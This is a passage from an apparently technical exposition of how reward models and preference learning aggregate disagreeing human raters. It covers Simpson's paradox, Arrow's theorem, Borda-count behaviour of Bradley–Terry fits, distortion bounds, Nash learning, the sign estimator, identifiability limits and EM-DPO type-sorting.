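Even the full table might not show which answer each user prefers. If user 1 cares more about bullet points than about the other two features combined, user 1 will still prefer an answer with all three. The surest test is to show people one complete answer with all the features and one with none, and ask which they prefer.

### Ahead in every group and behind overall

The same kind of trouble can affect a comparison between two models. A hundred users rate model P and another hundred rate model Q, with these approvals:

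| Model | Coders | Writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Q | 17 of 20 (85%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |

Model Q has a higher approval rate than model P among both coders and writers, but P's overall rate is 15 points higher. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because coders approve of both models more often than writers do and P got most of its ratings from coders. If equal numbers of coders and writers had rated each model, Q would have led by 67.5% to 60%.

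The same reversal can occur with a feature of the answers, for example if P is answers that contain a table and Q is answers that don't. Tables might look popular only because they appear mostly in answers to coders, who are easier to please.

The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied in autumn 1973 and 35% of the women. Yet in most of the departments that *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) examines, women had the higher admission rate. The overall gap arose because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend*, found several such paradoxes in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

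Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm. When the researchers separated the questions by context, they found that bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse on ambiguous questions.

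To detect a Simpson reversal, the developer needs a record of the group or task behind each rating. The table alone is not enough to decide whether to act on the overall or the within-group figures. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) also distinguishes detecting a reversal from choosing which figure to use. If people were coders or writers before they tried the models, comparing within groups is fairer. Splitting the ratings by something the models affect, such as conversation length, would be a mistake. If Q tends to solve problems quickly, comparing only conversations of equal length would remove part of what makes it better.

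Assigning users to models at random would give P and Q similar mixes of coders and writers, apart from chance. Ordinary feedback is rarely this balanced because users choose what to ask, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends planned data collection for this reason. Showing both models' answers to the same user also removes the imbalance for that pair. A leaderboard that combines many pairs can still be skewed if one model is compared with its rivals mostly on code and another mostly on prose.

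Q's lead in both groups also does not mean that a particular coder would prefer it, because the 85% and the 80% come from different people, none of whom rated both models.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

After these examples it is natural to look for a better way of combining people's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, for rankings, every method has to give up something that seems reasonable. Suppose a finite number of people each rank more than two alternatives, perhaps with ties. Then no rule for combining their rankings meets all five of these conditions:

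- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

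Majority voting on each pair fails the social ordering condition, as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows. A reward model can't fail it, since numerical scores always put answers in some order. It usually fails independence instead, meaning that which of two answers scores higher can depend on what people think of other answers. Suppose one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first rater then moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed which of A and B they prefer. This points system is the Borda count, and Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as it does when raters compare every pair equally often.

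*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that any rule meeting the other conditions must hand every decision to one person. That is correct, but developers can avoid this by giving up the independence condition, which reward models already violate. The theorem doesn't show that pooling feedback is pointless or that every real group will run into trouble. For example, majority voting produces no cycles among people who disagree only about length. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn against reading Arrow's result as proof that direct public input cannot work, because the conditions that matter depend on the decision.

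Arrow's theorem restricts any ranking made from individual rankings alone, so using those rankings to give each answer a numerical score does not avoid it. Richer information from the raters could help. If they grade answers from 1 to 7, a developer can rank the answers by their median grade, which meets suitably restated versions of all five conditions when the number of raters is odd. But a 5 has to mean roughly the same thing to every rater. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies if people have very different thresholds for awarding each grade.

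The same goes for strength of preference. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between people. The 1.2-point average in the college admissions example depended on such a comparison, because it treated a point for a low-income student as equal to a point for a high-income one.

Reward models also face a difficulty that Arrow's theorem does not cover, because his voters rank a fixed list, whereas raters compare only a few answers and the model must score the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Even when such a model fits the comparisons as well as its formula allows, it can give the lower of two scores to the answer that every rater prefers. This can happen when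 the two answers have almost identical features, because the weights that decide between them depend mostly on comparisons of other answers. More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the mistake.

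## How one reward model weighs people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, however much the raters disagreed about it. The formula used to fit the model determines how much each rater's opinion counts towards that score, even if the developer never chose a weighting. In simple cases, we can calculate this weighting exactly.

### Scores follow average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, whatever mixture of people gave the feedback. The theorem covers an idealised case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

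Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It settles when, for every answer A,

average predicted win rate of A = average actual win rate of A

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it rises whenever A's score rises. Every answer is compared against the same set of answers, so of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry.

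The fit therefore matches each answer's overall win rate, but it can get the result between two particular answers wrong. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two raters rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so it wins 70% and gets the higher score. This cannot happen with only two answers, because the score then follows the majority, as *Differential Voting* (2026) notes.

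Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this seemingly routine data cleaning changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. A would then come first.

If raters always pick the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. So a student who ranks the answer with the grant information first raises its score by the same amount whether the information is slightly useful or makes college affordable.

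Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the fit ranks answers by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer. The grant example does not meet this condition because students disagree much more about the grant information than about the rest of the answer.

### How strong preferences lose influence

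Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who would gain 1 point from an option picks it 73% of the time, while someone who would lose 3 points picks it only 5% of the time. This difference might protect a minority with strong preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that it often doesn't. In one version of their example, 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose 3 points. The option's share of the votes is

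0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

so the reward model gives it a positive score, of about 0.1. Its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2. If the minority lost 100 points instead of 3, the average would fall to −29.3, but the option would still win 51% of the votes. The minority were already rejecting it almost every time, and they had no way to reject it more.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the weighting for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They assume that each person values answers in the same way, with personal weights, and that the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve. The fitted weights are then proportional to

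the average, over all people, of V × (the person's own weights)

where V is the average variance of that person's choices. For a single choice the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first answer. It is 0.25 for someone who might as well toss a coin and about 0.05 for someone who is 95% sure.

Suppose answers vary independently, and by the same amount, in detail and friendliness. Half the users give detail a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1. The other half give detail no weight and friendliness a weight of 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness. But the first half have stronger preferences, so their choices are more predictable. This makes V lower for them, at about 0.14, than for the other half, at about 0.21. As a result, the fitted reward model gives friendliness almost a quarter as much weight as detail.

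The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that a person's influence on the fit levels off as their preferences get stronger, because V shrinks but multiplies weights that are growing. Someone for whom two answers typically differ by 10 points has about twice as much influence as someone for whom they differ by 1, whereas an average of utilities would give them ten times as much. This effect is milder than the one Aouad and colleagues describe, since they conclude that the fit ignores people whose preferences are extremely strong.

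This may sometimes be good. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Why compromises win

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. These are the utilities:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
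|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. It usually gets the votes of types 1 and 3 against a short summary, for instance, and the count doesn't reflect that type 2 feels much more strongly than they do.

The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, though it would win two-thirds if raters always picked the summary they preferred. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the last stage of training can magnify small gaps between scores. If the penalty for moving away from the original assistant is weak enough, the assistant will write medium summaries nearly all the time.

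It is debatable whether this is a fault. One could reasonably prefer the medium summary because it gives everyone something, while each of the others leaves two-thirds of users with nothing. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broad acceptability, and mention the old criticism that it rewards blandness.

### How other answers change the winner

A Borda count is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals an answer meets. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive this can be with two equally common types of user and three answers:

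| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B beats A in 50.2% of their comparisons. Against C, A wins 57% and B wins 52%. B gets the highest score if C makes up 2% of the answers the developer samples for comparison, but A overtakes B if C makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the result.

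The proportions are often accidental, because a language model may write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and every paraphrase of C counts as another rival. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It makes the scores much less sensitive to near-copies, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

To see whether such things happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They divided people into Republicans, Democrats and those who leaned to neither party, and used how often each group chose an option to estimate how much the group valued it.

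With all options sampled equally, the third option had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. When a fifth of the sampling was moved from some options to others, the third option no longer had the highest Borda count.

Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 Pew questions and the top option in 136. These results are suggestive, but the utilities are estimates that treat everyone in a political group as alike, and answering a survey about cars is different from comparing a chatbot's replies. The study shows that ordinary political disagreement is enough to produce the problem, but not how often the problem affects reward models.

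### How much average utility can be lost

An unhelpful ranking matters more if the winning answer is far worse than the best one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = (best achievable average utility) / (average utility achieved), for the worst possible population

A distortion of 1 would mean that a method always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a distortion of 3 means that it might achieve only a third of that. The definition needs a common scale, so each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies differences in utility by a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. Gölz and colleagues suggest that someone might pick the worst possible answer over the best about 1% of the time, which makes β about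 4.6.

They proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

when there are many possible answers. For β = 4.6, this is 2.34. The formula compares two slopes. For small differences in utility, the chance of picking the better answer rises by about 1.15 percentage points for each hundredth of a point. Over the whole range from 0 to 1 it rises by only 0.49 on average, and 1.15 / 0.49 is 2.34.

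A simple example nearly reaches this limit. Suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of any other answer. But the votes on every pair of answers split almost exactly 50–50, because the few people who strongly prefer A balance the many who slightly prefer something else. A tiny adjustment to the numbers makes the split exact, so the votes can't be used to identify A.

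Gölz and colleagues showed that the standard fit has a worse guarantee, with distortion that is above this limit and grows at least in proportion to β. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved that Borda count's distortion is at most twice the limit if people rank all the answers under an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. For β = 4.6, this lowers the upper bound on its distortion from 5.5 to 4.7, so the winning answer has at least about a fifth of the best average utility.

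These guarantees assume that training can move the assistant to any answer. In practice, training keeps the assistant close to its original version, and the standard method can then do much worse. Consider an example like those Gölz and colleagues use, but with simpler numbers. Suppose 95% of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as A or B, but the original assistant hardly ever writes C.

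Because A and B are mostly compared with C, their scores depend almost entirely on how often they beat it. A does so 4.8% of the time and B 5.9%, because a few people like B very much. B therefore scores higher than A, although A wins 68% of the votes between the two and has nearly four times the average utility. This wouldn't matter if the assistant could write C, but the penalty prevents that, so training pushes it towards B. In the worst cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β, and for some choices of which answers to pair, it has no upper limit.

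The same fit also ranks whole assistants on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two assistants' replies. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked assistant need not be the most useful on average. The ranking also depends on which assistants are compared with each other, so they are concerned that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked assistants more often.

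Distortion measures the loss in the worst possible population, and typical losses may be far smaller. The results also cover one prompt at a time, assume unlimited data, and leave out the errors a reward model makes on answers nobody rated.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains an assistant on win rates without first reducing them to a score for each answer. It treats training as a game between two versions of the assistant. Each version writes an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other's. The method looks for the version with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. In practice, developers approximate this by training the assistant against copies of itself.

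If one answer beats every other by a majority, and nothing restricts the assistant, this version always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning equals the lower limit, which is 2.34 for β = 4.6. This holds however the developer samples the pairs and however closely the assistant must stay to its original version. Nash learning produces an assistant that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted assistant, including the best one, so its average utility cannot be too far below the best one's.

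This improves the guarantee, but it doesn't fix every example. In the case where 70% gain 1 point and 30% lose 3, Nash learning still picks the harmful option, because 53% of votes favour it. It also still picks the medium summary, which narrowly beats the other two. It does solve the problem of the third answer, at least in Shirali and colleagues' example, where B beats both A and C and so wins no matter how often C appears.

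### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a smaller change, which keeps the reward model but replaces the measure of fit. Standard training fits the scores to the percentage of votes each answer gets. Their sign estimator counts only how often the scores put two answers in the same order as the rater did. For any one pair, that count is highest when the scores favor the answer most raters preferred.

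This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who differs from the average, another differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A and B have the same average utility. Everyone who prefers A by some amount then has a counterpart who prefers B by that amount, so the votes split evenly. If everyone then valued A a little more, A would get more than half the votes, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

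This works in the example of detail and friendliness. The two halves of the population are symmetric around the average, so with enough data the sign estimator, unlike the standard fit, gives friendliness its correct average weight of zero.

But the symmetry assumption rules out a minority with unusually strong preferences, which is the case where the standard fit looks worst. When 70% of people gain 1 point and 30% lose 3, the average is a loss of 0.2 points, with the majority 1.2 points above it and the minority 2.8 below. The sign estimator picks the majority's choice, so it gets the answer wrong too. A developer would need some reason to believe in symmetry before relying on it, and can't get one from single anonymous votes.

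Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a summary of these answers and asked how likely the person would be to prefer one reply over the other. They used the results to estimate how much weight each simulated person gave to the features of the replies, and treated the average of these weights as the true value.

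With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard fit's weights pointed 63° away from the true average, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relationship. The sign estimator reduced this error to 41° and lowered the share of pairs that the reward model put in the wrong order from 12% to 8%. With twelve times the variance in people's preferences, it lowered that share from 18% to 11%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that kept track of who gave which answer and sorted people into groups.

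The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. But a language model's imitations of 200 people may be more alike, or more balanced, than the people themselves. The remaining error of 41° is also large.

### Asking more of each rater

Other methods recover average utility without assuming symmetry, but they need richer data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) considers asking each person to compare the same two assistants on the same task several times. Even with a million people, one vote each shows only the average chance that an option wins, while ten votes each would begin to separate people who mildly favour the option from those who almost never pick it.

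They proved that the number of repeats has to grow with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two assistants. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. This is encouraging in theory, but it assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, and people who remember their last answer will probably give it again. Existing data also has far too few repeats. A Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

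Shirali and colleagues instead suppose that the developer knows each rater's type and gets a vote from every type on every pair. Their method keeps only the unanimous votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone picks an option, rather than everyone rejecting it, depend on the sum of their utilities. If seven people on a panel each gain 1 point from an option and three each lose 3, the sum is −2, so a unanimous rejection is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely as a unanimous approval. Keeping only the unanimous votes therefore gives the right answer, even though most individual votes favour the option.

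Only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly on such votes and is sure to reach the right average must discard every split vote. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

All these repairs aim to estimate users' average preferences, and none recovers an individual's preferences. In the earlier example, even a perfect method would give friendliness a weight of zero, although half the users dislike it and the other half want nothing else. When the comparisons are anonymous, a developer generally can't infer the two types of user from the average.

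### A warning that people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least making the disagreement visible. In their method, distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, it outputs a mean and a spread, and training adjusts both to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The spread is meant to represent differences in what raters wanted, so it should remain no matter how much data the developer collects.

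The researchers summarise the result for a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves. A low value suggests hidden context, such as raters following different instructions. On Anthropic's dataset, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons. When the researchers mixed the two without labels, it dropped to 0.53.

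A developer can also use the spread to make an assistant more cautious, judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. In another version of the method, this lowered the share of jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher, from 32% to 13%, without reducing accuracy about which answers were helpful.

One person's inconsistency can widen the spread, just as disagreement between people can. Even when the spread does reflect disagreement, it shows only that an answer is divisive. An assistant that knows its users are split over friendliness still doesn't know which side the current user is on.

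## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose a developer shows each of a million people one pair of answers and records only which answer they picked. For any pair that enough people saw, the developer learns almost exactly what share of people prefer each answer. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), these shares are the preference information in pairwise data, and a Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores whose predictions come closest to them. To learn what different kinds of people want, the developer has to infer the population from the shares, but very different populations can produce the same shares.

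### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as detail and friendliness. If β is a person's list of weights and d is the first answer's features minus the second's, the first answer is worth β·d more to that person than the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the first answer with probability σ(β·d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

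Now suppose that half the population has the weights β and the other half has exactly opposite weights, −β. Then

share who pick the first answer = ½ σ(β·d) + ½ σ(−β·d) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every pair of answers splits 50–50, exactly as if nobody cared. This is true whatever β is, so the data would be the same if people were split over length, over friendliness or over nothing at all. The mixture is not identifiable, and another million comparisons would not help. A reward model fitted to this data gives every answer the same score, which is right about average utility and wrong about every single person.

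Few real populations divide this neatly, but opposing groups within a larger population can still cancel each other out. If those groups make up 60% of the population, the other 40% determine which answer wins each comparison. The result looks like a mild preference that everyone shares.

### Lasting disagreement, inconsistency and forced choices

A 50–50 split doesn't have to come from opposed groups. Everyone might be choosing more or less at random, or nobody might see any difference between the answers and people might pick one only because the interface makes them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly which of these explanations a given vote allows. They describe a population's response to one pair with three numbers:

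- μ is the average preference, from −1 if everyone picks B to +1 if everyone picks A.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their own average choice.
- α is the share of responses that would have been a tie or an abstention if the interface had allowed it.

They assume that people who have to choose without a preference pick each answer half the time. The vote then determines μ, but τ and α can take any values that satisfy

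α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the earlier example, 73 out of 100 people picked A, so μ is 0.46. The share of hidden ties could range from 0 to 54%. If there are no hidden ties, persistent disagreement could range from 0, when each person picks A 73% of the time, to 0.79, when 73 people always pick A and 27 always pick B.

The right response to split votes depends on why people's votes differ. A developer might average the votes if people are inconsistent, personalize the assistant if they have a lasting disagreement, or ask a better question if they saw no difference between the options. Saravanan and colleagues proved that when two populations produce the same votes, no test based on those votes can be right more than half the time for both populations.

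Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency. In the example, two people disagree 39% of the time. If people also contradict their own earlier answers 39% of the time, the disagreement is all inconsistency, and if they never do, it is all lasting. In general, the gap between these two rates is τ/2. Letting people abstain reveals α directly. In simulations, a rule that used only anonymous votes picked the right response about as often as chance, while one that also used repeated answers and abstentions picked it reliably.

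People who repeat a remembered answer will make inconsistency look like a lasting preference. Even real, lasting disagreement may have little to do with values, since two raters who interpret the instructions differently will keep disagreeing as long as they hold those interpretations.

### How many people could have a given favourite

Even when every rater is consistent, anonymous pairwise comparisons may not reveal how many people favour each answer. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, even though B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first.

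Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example without ties. One population has three equal groups, which rank the answers A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. In the other, two-thirds rank them A, B, C and one-third C, B, A. In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each time by two to one. Yet a third of the first population likes B best, and nobody in the second does.

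The votes do limit how many people can have a given favourite. Suppose X beats Y with 90% of the votes and beats Z with 80%. At most 80% of people can have X as their favourite, because the other 20% prefer Z to it. The share is lowest if the 10% who prefer Y and the 20% who prefer Z are all different people, which leaves 70%. With three options, then,

(X's win rate against Y) + (X's win rate against Z) − 1 ≤ share whose favourite is X ≤ the lower of the two win rates

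If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. These bounds are similar in kind to Duncan and Davis's bounds for group totals. In the 50–50 example, they allow B's share to be anything from 0 to 50%, and the two populations are at the ends of that range.

The lower limit falls quickly as the number of options grows. If X wins 90% of the votes against each of nine other options, it could be the favourite of 10% to 90% of people.

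Kim and colleagues use similar reasoning to define feasible population shares. They imagine dividing the population into groups by favourite answer. A set of shares is feasible if groups of those sizes could have produced the observed votes. Working out every feasible set is difficult, so they rely only on the upper limit for each answer's share, which is that answer's lowest win rate.

Kim and colleagues tested their upper limits on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The limits averaged 19%, nearly four times the average true share, which must be 5% for 20 films. They nonetheless consider the limits meaningfully tight. They also use the limits to decide how often an assistant should give each answer, which is a question of policy as well as inference.

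All these limits assume that people always pick the answer they prefer. Suppose everyone values X one point above both Y and Z but chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. X wins only 73% of its comparisons, so an upper limit of 73% on the share of people whose favourite is X would be wrong, because the true share is 100%. With inconsistent raters, the limits describe at best what people would pick on one occasion.

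### One choice among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend showing each person three answers and asking for the best one. In the 50–50 example, B would then get either none or half of the votes, so the developer could tell the two populations apart.

This also works when people are inconsistent. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length. Half the people gain 2 points for each step up in length, and the other half lose 2 points. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. But when people choose among all three, 44% pick the long answer, 44% the short one and only 12% the medium one. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third of the votes.

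The general result comes from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to AI feedback. It assumes that people value answers by a weighted sum of known features and choose according to the version of the Bradley–Terry model for several options. One choice from each of an unlimited number of people then determines the whole distribution of weights, under four conditions:

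- Each person chooses among at least three options.
- The options' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough. If m<sub>l</sub> is the average of the l-th power of the size of β, every m<sub>l</sub> must be finite and the sum of m<sub>l</sub><sup>−1/l</sup> over all l must be infinite.

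The condition on extreme weights is mild. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all meet it. The other conditions are harder to satisfy with real feedback. Long answers are usually more detailed, so length and detail may not vary freely. A developer can assign prompts to hired raters at random, but ordinary users write their own, and people who ask about code may also want a different style of answer. The theorem also doesn't show how many people a developer would need in practice.

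Even when the conditions hold, the developer learns how preferences are distributed, but not necessarily which preferences each person has. In the example, someone who picks the long answer almost certainly belongs to the half that likes length, but someone who picks the medium one is equally likely to belong to either half.

### Two answers from the same person

Another option is to keep using paired comparisons but record which choices came from the same person. If people are split over length, someone who picks the longer answer once will probably do so again. If nobody cares about length, a person's first choice doesn't help predict whether they will pick the longer answer next time.

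Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough to rank answers by average utility. They also proved that standard estimation methods cannot recover from such data how much people vary in the value they place on one answer over another. Two linked answers per person make it possible to estimate this variation, starting from the formula

variance in people's chance of picking A = share who would pick A twice − (share who pick A)²

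In the earlier example, 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose 3, so it wins 52.6% of the votes. If everyone had the same 52.6% chance of picking it, 27.7% of people would pick it twice. Because people's chances differ, 37.5% would. The researchers train a model on each person's answers to different questions and use it to predict how often someone would pick the same option twice, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

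Converting this variance into points of utility gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favored compromise answers, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average utility.

The correction is only approximate, and it does not fix the 70–30 example. Ordinary training scores the option at about 0.10. At the strength the theory suggests, the correction raises this to about 0.17, although the true average is −0.2. The variance shows that people differ, but not that the minority loses far more than the majority gains.

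In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and that two per person are enough to find the whole distribution. This seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The proofs assume that everyone's list of weights has the same overall size, which rules out a minority that cares more about everything, and that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen way.

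Under those assumptions, the average is easy to find. The developer asks people to compare pairs of answers whose features differ in randomly chosen ways, then subtracts the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's for each vote. One person's results, averaged, point in the same direction as that person's weights. Because everyone's weights have the same size, the average over all people points in the direction of the population's average weights.

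Single anonymous comparisons reveal only the part of the distribution of preferences that would change if everyone's preferences were reversed. If half of a population holds the opposite preferences to the other half, the reversal leaves the distribution unchanged, so single comparisons don't show that the population is divided. Two comparisons known to come from the same person reveal the rest of the distribution.

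Ge and colleagues also proved that a single graded comparison per person can be enough. The developer asks whether one response is better than another by more than some fixed amount, and almost any amount works. Suppose two responses are equally friendly but one is longer. If people are split over length, half will say the longer one is much better. If they are split over friendliness instead, nobody will. The method requires "much better" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is a strong assumption about real raters.

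Developers have recorded ties, preference strengths and the link between one person's answers, then discarded them. Keeping the link need not reduce privacy much. For the methods described here, a random code shared by two of a person's answers would be enough, and it wouldn't need to identify the person.

### Many answers from each person

With enough varied answers from one person, a developer can estimate that person's weights directly. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry formula can be turned around to give

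β·d = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

where p is the person's chance of picking the first answer. Suppose someone picks the more detailed of two otherwise identical answers 88% of the time and the friendlier one 27% of the time. Their weights are then about 2 for detail and −1 for friendliness.

Each new feature requires at least one more kind of comparison, and estimating each percentage takes many answers. Realistic reward models use very many features, but the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset completed 26 conversations.

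The choice of questions also matters. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that comparisons the developer did not select can often be enough to predict someone's next choice but not to recover their weights, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if the answers always differ greatly in detail and only slightly in friendliness, someone who cares mostly about detail will decide by detail every time. Their choices will be easy to predict but will reveal almost nothing about how they feel about friendliness. A developer who can select the questions can recover both weights efficiently.

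### Sorting people into types

Real datasets usually have too few answers per person to estimate everyone's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore assume that people belong to a small number of types, and propose a method called EM-DPO to find the types and train an assistant for each.

EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit a model when some of the information is missing. Here the missing information is each person's type. The method starts with several copies of the same assistant, one for each type, and a rough initial grouping of the raters. It then alternates between two steps:

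1. Estimate each rater's type. The chance that a rater belongs to a type is proportional to the type's share of the population, multiplied by the probability that its copy of the assistant gives to each of the rater's choices.
2. Retrain the copies. Every copy trains on all the data, but gives each rater's choices a weight equal to the chance that the rater belongs to its type. The average of these chances becomes the type's new share of the population.

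Suppose there are two equally common types, and a rater has made three choices. The first copy assigns these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. The second assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.06. The rater's choices therefore get a weight of 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.06), or about 85%, for the first copy and 15% for the second.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated population that included users with opposite preferences that cancel out. They used 990 short phrases from a personality test, each scored on one of five traits. "Act wild and crazy", for example, counts towards extraversion. They invented three personalities. P1 likes phrases that express openness and extraversion and dislikes those that express neuroticism, P2 has exactly the opposite tastes, and P3 likes conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each simulated user made a single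 choice from either two or three phrases.

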